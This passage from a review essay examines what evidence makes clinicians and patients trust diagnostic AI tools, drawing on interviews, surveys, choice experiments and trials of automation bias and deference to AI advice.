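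The 11 clinicians did not all ask for the same evidence. One cardiologist would trust the tool once researchers had properly validated it and clinical guidelines included it, but pointed out that a tool validated in one group does not always suit the individual patient. Another wanted proof, from all kinds of patient groups, that patients do better when doctors use the algorithm. Stored records from ten hospitals could not supply that proof, although they might help to persuade a guideline committee. Five of the 11 also found it important that their colleagues trusted and used the tool, though this is weak evidence if the colleagues are all waiting for each other to use it first.

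Some clinicians in Jordan insisted on local proof. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions. A senior cardiologist would not fully trust a tool until it had proved safe "in our patients and in our hospital". By that standard, good results from ten varied foreign hospitals would not be enough.

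Several participants worried that developers had trained their models mostly on Western patients. An infectious disease specialist noted that antibiotic resistance differs between Jordan and the United States, so software trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist said that many patients take herbal remedies without telling anyone, and software cannot warn of an interaction with a remedy it has no record of. Local conditions may matter more for treatment decisions like these than for reading an X-ray, but the mix of patients also affects a diagnostic tool's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Multi-site results could ease the worry if some of the test sites resembled Jordanian hospitals, but results from many American and European sites alone would not.

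Seventeen of the 22 Jordanian participants were also concerned about confident mistakes. A consultant surgeon explained that a junior doctor's error is usually easy to detect, because the doctor sounds unsure or has skipped part of the examination. A wrong answer from software may look just like a right one, and a junior colleague may not dare to question it. Sensitivity and specificity do little to address this concern, even when they are measured at many hospitals. A clinician with this concern needs to know whether the tool is well calibrated and whether it flags cases it is likely to get wrong. Several of the less experienced participants were keener on AI than their seniors, and one emergency doctor in a second year of practice compared it to a silent supervisor. If this pattern is general, less experienced clinicians may ask for less evidence even though they are less able to catch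 a tool's mistakes.

A senior oncology nurse did not want to examine the evidence, and would trust a tool if the hospital said it was verified and safe. "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm," the nurse said. This is reasonable, since nobody expects nurses to reread the trials behind every drug they use, but it means that whether the nurse's trust is justified depends on how good the hospital's checks are. Doctors may be in a similar position. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, a survey that included 19 clinicians, eight of them answered "I don't know" to a question about checking new data before using a model on them. Nine did not know how to test a model against inputs designed to fool it. Overall, the clinicians considered explainability the most important factor in trusting a tool, followed by large datasets for training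 and validation.

For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed six clinicians in Northern Ireland and seven members of the public about AI in lung cancer care. A radiographer expected suppliers to advertise a tool's sensitivity and specificity, and the patient's report to include them. A nurse wanted to know how effective the tool was, and on what evidence, before recommending it to patients. A medical physicist pointed out, as few others did, that specialists in Northern Ireland and France would outline the same structure on a scan differently, so a model trained on one country's outlines could look inaccurate in the other. The physicist also thought that a colleague who had used a tool successfully in their own centre would persuade more sceptics than a lecture would.

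Interviews like these can show what reasons people have, but they don't reliably show how common each reason is. Drogt and colleagues warn that their counts do not measure how important a theme is. A cardiologist may not mention validation because the interview ran out of time, or may mention it because a medical researcher seems to expect it. Many of the Jordanian participants were also talking about tools they had never used.

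### Guidelines, trusted bodies and published trials

Surveys reach more people but offer them a fixed list of answers. In the UK's breast screening programme, two specialists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In *AI in breast screening mammography*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022) asked these specialists which of six kinds of evidence would convince them to introduce AI in their workplace. Of the 87 respondents, 77% called national guidelines essential. Studies with nationally representative data were essential to 65%, independent prospective studies to 60% and studies with local data to 43%. Another 42% called local data desirable. The specialists saw little value in performance data from the companies that sell the tools.

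A nationally representative dataset is the closest of the six options to multi-site validation, because no single hospital's patients represent a whole country. It is not quite the same, because a national average can hide poor performance at an individual clinic, and none of the options included results for each site.

The British readers also seem to care less about local evidence than the Jordanian cardiologist does. This may be because they all work in one programme, with common rules for accrediting readers and inviting women, so national data already describe patients much like their own. A hospital in Amman that imports software from abroad has no such assurance. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a large and varied national dataset could replace local testing at centres that lack the resources for it.

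The most popular answer was national guidelines, although a guideline is, strictly speaking, a committee's interpretation of evidence rather than evidence itself. A clinician who asks for one is asking someone else to weigh the evidence. One respondent also wrote that national guidelines were vital partly for "medicolegal protection", meaning that a clinician who followed them would be safer in court if a patient came to harm.

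Only about 10% of the country's screening readers responded, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The questionnaire dates from May 2020, when few of them had any experience of AI tools. Most had a positive view of AI in screening and approved of letting it replace one of the two human readers, although the research available at the time fell well short of what they called essential. De Vries and colleagues think the readers may not have known how weak that research was. Judging by the written comments, their support may also have depended on further testing.

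The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed a much larger group of 1,692 respondents for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 88% said it was important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor them over time, and 86% wanted their practice or hospital and its software supplier to guarantee data privacy. Recommendations from leaders in their practice or specialty mattered to 48%, and use by other physicians they knew to 44%. The doctors thus said they cared much more about formal validation than about what their colleagues do, though they may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. The Dutch cardiologists and the physicist in Northern Ireland were more open about this influence, but they may simply differ from the doctors in the survey.

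The question about validation doesn't show whether a doctor agreed because the tool has passed a test, because a trusted body ran the test, or because somebody will keep watching the results. It is also unclear what kind of tool the respondents had in mind. Summarising medical research was the most common use of AI, at 39%, while 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Validating software that looks for cancer is a different task from validating software that drafts notes, and a doctor might reasonably want evidence from several hospitals only for the cancer software.

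A smaller group of 422 physicians chose up to two kinds of evidence they look for when deciding whether to use an AI tool. Half chose peer-reviewed literature, 40% chose US clinical trials and 24% chose openness about how physicians helped develop the tool. A peer-reviewed paper may cover one hospital or many, so these answers don't show much about how many physicians want results from several hospitals.

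The AMA's results also show that physicians worry about blame. When physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust and adoption, they put clear liability rules first, ahead of monitoring after a product reaches the market and more oversight of medical devices by bodies such as the FDA. In the previous round, from November 2024, AMA (2025) found that 82% of 1,183 physicians considered validation by a trusted entity important, and the same share considered it important not to be liable for an AI model's errors. A doctor who asks for validation may want to know whether the tool works, or may want a way to justify having used it if it fails. Results from several hospitals are good evidence of whether it works, but a single official endorsement might be enough to justify using it.

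The 2024 round also included the item closest to multi-site evidence. Asked what information would help them understand a tool's capabilities, 76% of physicians rated "demonstrated usefulness & efficacy among similar practices" as useful. That figure is weak evidence that physicians particularly want this information, because all 15 items scored between 65% and 80%. The highest-rated item was a list of the tool's primary features, ahead of performance metrics at 73%, yet few doctors would prefer a list of features to knowing whether the tool works. Respondents probably rated most items useful because they didn't have to choose between them, and the small differences in scores probably depend on the wording.

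### Making clinicians choose

A choice experiment deals with this problem by making people give something up. Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, ran one with 91 doctors and nurse practitioners who work in primary care in the United States. American women often make decisions about breast cancer screening with these providers. Hendrix first interviewed four providers to find out which features of an AI tool for reading mammograms mattered to them, then tested the questionnaire on another four.

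Each participant made 15 choices between two imaginary AI products that differed in up to six features. Each time, they could also say that they would rather have a radiologist read the mammogram without AI. On-screen notes gave the average US radiologist's error rates for comparison: about 15% of cancers missed and false alarms for 11% of women without cancer. Participants had to assume that all options cost the same, whereas a later experiment with German radiologists also measured willingness to pay.

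The table shows the three levels of each feature, with Hendrix's estimated coefficient for each level in brackets. The last two columns follow from the coefficients.

| Feature | Least preferred level | Middle level | Most preferred level | Range | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% (−1.38) | 89% (0.08) | 94% (1.30) | 2.68 | 28% |
| Specificity | 85% (−0.93) | 89% (0.19) | 94% (0.75) | 1.68 | 18% |
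| Transparency | Nobody understands the reasoning (−0.77) | Only AI experts do (−0.02) | Clinicians do (0.79) | 1.56 | 16% |
| Supporting evidence | Observational data (−0.82) | Randomised trial and observational data (0.40) | Randomised trial (0.42) | 1.24 | 13% |
| Diversity of data | 50% of patients well represented (−0.57) | 75% (−0.03) | 100% (0.59) | 1.16 | 12% |
| Radiologist involvement | Reviews no images (−0.75) | Reviews the 30% most likely to show cancer (0.34) | Reviews all images (0.41) | 1.16 | 12% |

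A coefficient measures how much a level adds to a product's appeal, compared with the average of the three levels for that feature. Adding up a product's six coefficients gives its total score. In the statistical model, the probability that a respondent with average preferences picks product A over product B depends on the difference between their scores:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

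Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Suppose two products are identical except that A has a randomised trial behind it and B has only observational data, from studies that did not assign the tool at random. Their scores differ by 0.42 − (−0.82) = 1.24, and the respondent has a 78% probability of picking A. If the products differ only in sensitivity, with 94% for A and 85% for B, their scores differ by 2.68 and the probability of picking A rises to 94%.

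To compare whole features, Hendrix divided the range of each one by the sum of all six ranges:

relative importance = (highest coefficient − lowest coefficient) / sum of the six ranges

For supporting evidence, this is 1.24 / 9.48, or about 13%. Sensitivity ranks first by a wide margin. The last three features in the table are too close to rank with a sample of this size.

Evidence matters more to respondents than the 13% figure may suggest. Moving from observational data to a randomised trial adds 1.24 to a product's score, about the same as raising sensitivity from 89% to 94%, which adds 1.22. The average respondent would therefore be about equally happy with a tool that detects 94% of cancers and has only observational support as with one that detects 89% and has support from a randomised trial. The second tool would miss five more cancers for every 100 women with breast cancer.

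This trade is somewhat artificial because the experiment presented each tool's sensitivity as a fact, whereas in practice people can learn it only from evidence. A provider who accepts the figure of 94% has little reason to care how researchers arrived at it. In a real hospital, the provider would have to wonder whether it came from one favourable site and would fall to 85% at the next. The experiment may therefore understate how much people value evidence of accuracy, and it could hardly measure how much they value knowing that accuracy holds up across hospitals.

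Adding observational data to a randomised trial made no difference. The coefficient for both together was 0.40, against 0.42 for the trial alone. If providers think a trial is enough evidence by itself, this is unfortunate, because a trial may take place in one hospital, and observational studies are often the cheapest way to learn how a tool performs in others. But the respondents did not know how many hospitals took part in either kind of study, so the result does not show that they would ignore a ten-hospital observational study if the only trial came from a single centre.

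The feature closest to multi-site testing is the diversity of the data. Respondents clearly preferred tools whose training and validation data represented all patients well to tools whose data represented only half of them, by about as much as they valued the higher of the two steps in sensitivity. This is only a proxy for multi-site testing. One large city hospital may treat patients of every age and ethnic group, yet use a single make of scanner, and 20 suburban clinics may all serve much the same population. The Philips machines in the Swiss mammography study would have caused trouble however varied the women were.

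Transparency ranked slightly above supporting evidence. This fits the interviews, where clinicians often said they wanted to understand a tool's reasoning. The respondents wanted reasoning they could follow themselves, and gained much less from knowing that AI experts could follow it. Hekler and Buettner (2026) similarly observe in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that clinicians care more about the clinical relevance of a tool's output than about technical interpretability. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the providers wanted grounds for both intrinsic and extrinsic trust and did not treat one as a replacement for the other.

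Averages can hide disagreement, so Hendrix also used a model that sorts respondents into groups with similar preferences. About 45% put sensitivity first. Another 24% objected to AI working without supervision and cared most about having a radiologist check every image. For the remaining 31%, all the features mattered about equally. Applying the same formula to each group's coefficients gives sensitivity a weight of 37% in the first group, 19% in the second and 17% in the third. Supporting evidence was not the main concern of any group, but its weight was similar in all three, at 14%, 14% and 16%. In the third group, diversity of data had the largest weight, at 20%.

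### How far to rely on the percentages

An attribute's relative importance depends on which levels the researcher offers. If Hendrix had left out the tools with 85% sensitivity, and the other coefficients had kept the same distances from each other, the range for sensitivity would have shrunk from 2.68 to 1.22 and the sum of the ranges from 9.48 to 8.02. Sensitivity would have fallen from 28% to 15% and from first place to fourth, just behind supporting evidence, although nobody's preferences had changed. The weakest evidence on offer was observational data. Adding a level such as "tested only by the company that sells it", which the British readers thought little of, would probably have increased the weight of evidence. A statement such as "sensitivity is twice as important as evidence" therefore means little unless the levels are also reported.

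The sample is another weakness. Hendrix posted invitations to 350 providers at university-affiliated practices, and 22 of them (6%) took part. The other 69 came through snowball recruitment, in which participants invite people they know. Friends and colleagues tend to think alike, and 44% of the respondents worked in the western United States. The confidence intervals around the coefficients account for chance but not for bias in who was recruited. The sample was also too small to show reliably which providers belonged in which group. For one of the characteristics Hendrix examined, trust in radiologist colleagues, the software could not calculate a confidence interval.

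Other clinicians may well want something different from the primary care providers, who put sensitivity well ahead of specificity. Hendrix and other researchers later ran a similar experiment with 66 US radiologists, *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022). Of those invited, 44% took part. The radiologists were most interested in a tool that balanced sensitivity and specificity, with a sensitivity of 94% and marks on fewer than a quarter of the examinations. They also wanted to see the marks only after finishing their own reading. A likely reason for the different balance is that radiologists have to look at every false mark, while the provider who ordered the mammogram does not.

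Depending on the tool, between 46% and 60% of the radiologists intended to adopt any available version. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic but would change their minds if the features did not suit them. If these intentions are sincere, a better product, or perhaps better evidence for it, would mainly affect the second group's decisions.

A 2026 systematic review covered 27 studies that used choice experiments to examine AI in healthcare. Effectiveness, meaning how well the tool works, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications covered, so Hendrix's result for sensitivity is typical. The way a tool presents its results was also often studied, and it came last in nine applications. But the participants were health professionals in only seven of the studies, patients in some, and members of the general public in most. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial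 Intelligence* describes a separate experiment, also with the general public, involving 3,000 people in the United States. The review's results can't be used to calculate an average weight for evidence either, because each study used its own features and levels, which makes their percentages not comparable.

Choice experiments sometimes predict behaviour well. The reviewers cite research in which such experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices, which is a good reason to take them more seriously than a checklist. It is much weaker support for Hendrix's percentages, because the products were imaginary and nobody checked what the 91 providers later recommended to their patients. The providers gave up nothing by choosing the tool with a randomised trial, whereas in a clinic that choice might mean turning down software the hospital has already installed.

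Many clinicians have little say in which tools they use. In the AMA's 2024 survey, 29% of physicians said they had no influence on technology decisions in their practice, and another 36% said others considered their opinion but they had no direct influence. Among the British screening readers, 82% had never taken part in buying similar software. Clinicians' preference for well-tested tools may therefore have little effect on which tools they are given, though it could still affect how closely they follow the advice.

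## Does seeing the evidence change what clinicians do?

The primary care providers in Hendrix's study gave some weight to evidence when they chose between imaginary products, but they never had to act on a tool's advice. To test whether evidence changes how clinicians use a tool, researchers could give two groups the same tool, show only one group how it had performed at ten hospitals, and compare how much each group trusted it and how often each followed its right and wrong advice. A search of PubMed, a large index of medical papers, found no experiment that randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see a tool's results from other hospitals, though the search may have missed one. The closest experiments varied other information about a tool, attached research papers to its suggestions, or tested what clinicians do when its advice is wrong.

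### Telling doctors more about the tool

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US family doctors and internists between May 2023 and January 2024. Each read about a 33-year-old woman and a fictional AI tool called MedAssist, which used her records to recommend for or against treatment. In one version, the physician had to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and in the other, whether to refer her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

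The length of the MedAssist description was also randomly set at five or ten sentences. The short version covered how the hospital used the tool, how to operate it and which patient records it drew on. The long version added where its developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUROC.

The extra sentences made little difference. Physicians who read them rated their agreement with "I am confident in this decision" 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Kim and colleagues corrected for testing three outcomes (the p-value rose from 0.024 to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05). Agreement that MedAssist had improved the patient's care was 0.04 points higher, and agreement that it had improved the physician's confidence was 0.02 points lower. The extra sentences did not significantly change treatment decisions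 either.

The long description didn't include any external validation, so we can't conclude that physicians ignore it. They learned how well the tool ranked patients, but not whether it performed as well at any other hospital. Some of the added facts may also have offset each other. A good AUROC should raise confidence, while learning that the developers trained the tool somewhere else might lower it, as it did for the Jordanian clinicians who worried about Western data.

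The type of decision mattered more than the description. Physicians in the antidepressant scenario trusted MedAssist less than those in the referral scenario did, and said they relied more on their own examination. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 people working in acute care, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% for a critically ill one. A doctor may therefore want stronger evidence for the same tool when a mistake could do more harm.

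### Why did a familiar score win more trust?

Another experiment did show clinicians the kind of figures that validation studies produce. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Each participant assessed eight patients with sore throats from a description of the symptoms and a smartphone photograph of the throat.

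For the first four patients, the clinicians had the Modified Centor score, a well-known checklist that estimates the probability of strep throat from age and four signs and symptoms. For the other four, they had a mock-up of an AI tool in one of three randomly assigned versions. The first version showed the tool's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values next to those of a rapid strep test. The second charted how much features such as redness and pus contributed to the prediction, and the third showed photographs of similar and contrasting cases.

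| Support shown | Clinicians | Trust (out of 7) | Agreed with the advice | Strep cases identified | Patients without strep sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 121 | 4.95 | 42% | 10% | 30% |
| AI with performance figures | 39 | 4.65 | 69% | 62% | 45% |
| AI with feature chart | 39 | 4.62 | 63% | 60% | 51% |
| AI with example cases | 43 | 4.82 | 76% | 62% | 40% |

Clinicians trusted the AI with performance figures less than the Centor score, by 0.30 points in the raw averages and 0.41 after adjustment for differences between clinicians. The figures may not be the reason, because trust was about the same for the AI with the feature chart, which displayed no such figures. The differences in trust between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Every version of the AI came with supporting information, so the experiment cannot show whether performance figures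 raise or lower trust.

Gomez and colleagues mainly credit the Centor score's familiarity and its endorsement by bodies such as the American College of Physicians. That is plausible, since clinicians had probably used the score for years and the AI was new to them. The researchers had also chosen the AI's figures to be acceptable to clinicians, rather than taking them from a real test, and participants had no list of hospitals or patients that might have made the figures more convincing. But participants always saw the Centor score first, and with different patients, which could also have affected the ratings.

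The participants trusted the Centor score more than the AI but agreed more with the AI. Part of this gap between attitude and behaviour is an artefact of how the study measured agreement. For patients who did have strep throat, the Centor display gave a probability of only 11% to 17%, and the researchers counted this as advice to diagnose strep. A clinician who saw that figure and reasonably answered "no strep" was therefore counted as disagreeing with the score. The AI displayed "positive" or "negative", and it was always right.

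The decisions about further testing fit the trust ratings better. When the AI came with performance figures, clinicians ordered a confirmatory test for 45% of the patients without strep, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score. They may have accepted the AI's answer as the most likely one without trusting it enough to skip the test. The tool would therefore not save tests as a hospital might hope, even though clinicians mostly agreed with it.

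Little other evidence of this kind exists for remote consultations. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) found six eligible studies, and only the strep throat experiment had measured trust directly.

### Evidence for each suggestion

A sensitivity of 90% describes how a tool performs across many patients, but a doctor has to decide about one. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians often cite scientific papers when they check each other's suggestions. Based on this, they designed a tool that used GPT-3, an early large language model, to find relevant studies and display short summaries beside each AI recommendation.

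According to *When do Doctors Trust the AI's Recommendation?* (2023), a news summary of the work, doctors cared less about how an algorithm worked than about whether it had been validated in clinical trials, and these tools had not been. They liked the summaries, which were easy to follow. But a trial that supports a drug does not validate the software that recommends it, because the software may have misread the patient's records and recommended a good drug to the wrong person. The doctors' approval of the summaries also doesn't show that the papers helped them reject bad advice.

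A later study suggests that such papers can help or harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

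| Situation | Desired response | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source backed CORA, they were more than twice as likely to accept a correction they needed, but they also gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Following supported answers was still sensible on average, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and on 66% of the others.

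The study did not randomly assign the sources, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already half believes a wrong answer may read an ambiguous paper as supporting it. All participants saw both the answer and the sources, so the rise in accuracy could have come from the answers alone.

Letting doctors watch a system at work may have a similar effect. In Yan, Fang and colleagues' *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared two versions of an OpenAI model on 315 cases. In 84% of cases, they preferred the reasoning of the version that visibly searched the literature and used other tools, but they still ranked some of its wrong answers highly. Only three physicians took part, and none of them acted on the answers. The researchers measured what they call "behavioral trust" by having the physicians rank the answers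 they would be willing to adopt.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) measured separately what physicians think of advice and what they do with it. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, six suggestions were correct and two were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but some participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

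Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label did not significantly affect how often they diagnosed correctly. The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Radiologists and other physicians both did much better when the advice was correct, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time it was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues had no group that read the X-rays without advice, so some of these mistakes might have happened anyway. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in an experiment published in *JAMA*, compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when a standard model gave its prediction with an explanation, and fell by 11.3 points when a systematically biased model gave its prediction alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which cites the experiment, notes that visual explanations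 did not eliminate the harm. This is worrying for any hospital that expects its doctors to notice when an imported tool goes wrong, because a model that has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner could also make systematic errors.

The tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking is called *automation bias*. It can turn a modest fall in a tool's accuracy into harm. Suppose that a physician working alone is right with probability *p*, that the tool is right with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. In Chanda's study, physicians who were wrong accepted CORA's right answer 64.3% of the time. Those who were right gave in to its wrong answer 35.4% of the time. At those rates, the change in the physician's accuracy is:

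change = (1 − p) × a × 0.643 − p × (1 − a) × 0.354

A tool that is right 90% of the time adds about 2.6 percentage points to the accuracy of a physician who is also right 90% of the time. If the tool's accuracy drops to 80% at another hospital and the physician keeps relying on it as before, the physician's accuracy falls about 1.2 points below what it would be without the tool. A physician who is right 70% of the time would still gain about 10 points from the weaker tool. The rates used in this calculation come from quiz questions and would differ in a clinic, but the calculation shows why a weaker tool can hurt an expert and still help a less skilled colleague. Multi-site evidence could help if it led the expert to rely less on the tool at the second hospital.

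*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians with more trust in AI consistently accept more of its recommendations. It also reports that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so greater trust can mean accepting more of both.

Many researchers still measure clinicians' attitudes to AI in the hope that behaviour will follow. Of 57 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported increased trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, while 11 documented a favourable change in what clinicians did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes software that explained its output in terms dermatologists use. Clinicians trusted it more than a conventional system and felt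 more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Does it matter who answers first?

If doctors tend to adopt whatever answer they are shown, having them commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's may help. The US radiologists in the mammography choice experiment wanted to work this way. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 153 primary care physicians. Each made skin diagnoses from 12 images, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In half of the experimental conditions, called "human-first", physicians answered alone and then saw the AI's suggestion. In the "AI-first" conditions, they answered with the suggestion on screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared.

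Whether the AI went first made no clear difference to final accuracy. It did seem to affect how many physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues defined as being right only on images that the AI also got right. The largest increase was among physicians who saw a written explanation by a language model, whose deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also emphasises this effect.

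The evidence for it is weak. Xu and colleagues divided the physicians among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The definition also doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, because a physician who knows little dermatology will get the AI's hardest images wrong even without following its advice.

Wrong suggestions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy in the study, but this is less reassuring given their low skill at the task. Without help, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues found that medical students doing the same task were more deferential, so experience probably offers some protection. Still, the very experienced mammogram readers in the study described earlier did much worse when the suggestions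 were wrong.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) also tested AI as a first and as a second opinion in a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*. *AI Consilium* reports that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Asking for the doctor's opinion first seems a reasonable precaution because it takes little effort and keeps a record of independent judgement, but these two experiments don't show that it makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

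### Why might information have so little effect?

Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians may already have too much to read, citing a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of the alerts from prescribing software. Overload is a serious problem in a busy clinic, where few doctors would stop to study a table of results from ten hospitals. But it doesn't explain the MedAssist result well, because the participants had volunteered for a short paid survey and the longer description had only five extra sentences.

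The content of those sentences is a better explanation. An AUROC and a description of training data do little to help a physician decide whether one woman needs an antidepressant. Results from a clinic with similar patients, including how often the tool's recommendations proved right, would be more useful. Even the short description explained how the hospital used MedAssist, and physicians may have assumed that the hospital had already checked it. If so, the longer description confirmed something they already believed.

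The experiments were also too small to rule out modest effects. Based on the published p-value, the longer description could plausibly have changed perceived effectiveness by anywhere from −0.15 to 0.23 points on the five-point scale. Kim and colleagues can therefore exclude a large effect but not a small, useful one. The strep throat experiment had only about 40 clinicians for each version of the AI and could easily have missed a difference in trust of a third of a point. Measuring behaviour takes even larger samples. Researchers would need about 1,250 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of correct advice that clinicians accept.

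Clinicians may also come to trust tools mainly by using them. In the MedAssist survey, physicians with prior exposure to AI agreed more strongly that the tool had improved their confidence (by 0.27 points) and the patient's care (by 0.35). These differences were larger than any effect of the description. But the survey did not assign exposure at random, and physicians who like AI are more likely to have tried it. "Exposure" could also mean that a physician had used AI in research or felt able to explain how it works. Physicians with exposure did not report more trust in MedAssist or more willingness to use it, so the result supports the idea only weakly.

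Clinicians can also draw the wrong conclusions from experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

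The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Because they followed the labels, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. They could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it.

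How reliable the physicians thought the AI was did not predict how often they gave the drug, which is another example of trust in a tool differing from reliance on it. Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether the AI had been validated, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning based on outside evidence would have helped. It does weaken the argument that doctors can safely judge a tool from their own experience. Diagnostic tools pose a similar problem, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" result may not learn of the missed cancer for months, if ever.

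Colleagues are another source of trust. Several of the Dutch cardiologists and the physicist in Northern Ireland said that other people's use of a tool would influence them, and the profession's endorsement probably contributes to the Centor score's standing. Gaube's experiment suggests a limit, since radiologists thought more highly of advice from a supposed colleague but did not follow it more successfully. But that advice was a diagnosis, and a colleague who vouches for a tool over several months might have more effect. A respected colleague may also pass on evidence from elsewhere, so multi-site results could influence doctors who never read them.

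Gaube and colleagues propose letting clinicians practise on selected cases that reveal a tool's strengths and weaknesses before they use it on patients. Cases from hospitals where the tool did badly would suit this well, because clinicians could see the errors for themselves instead of reading an average. Asking doctors to judge when to trust the tool may not be enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small Japanese study, ten physicians who made this judgement for each case got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for ten who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who made the judgement were right about when to trust the AI in only 61.5% of cases.

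## What makes patients trust a diagnostic AI?

A radiologist can compare diagnostic software's output with the X-ray, but a patient usually hears the diagnosis from a doctor and may never learn that software contributed to it. Researchers have mostly used choice experiments to study what would make patients trust such software. Participants care about how well the tool works, whether a clinician is involved and who has approved it. Only one of the experiments described here varied whether a tool had passed external validation, and validation made little difference to people's choices.

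### A photo booth for rashes

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, reports the largest experiment, a survey of 3,000 US adults at the end of 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and going to a nearby clinic where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits, all at the same price. For each pair, they chose the visit they preferred and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. This produced 36,000 rated visits.

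The visits differed at random in six features. The table shows the average marginal component effect of each one, in percentage points.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
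| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| Training data represent the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information about the data | No significant difference | |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
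| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

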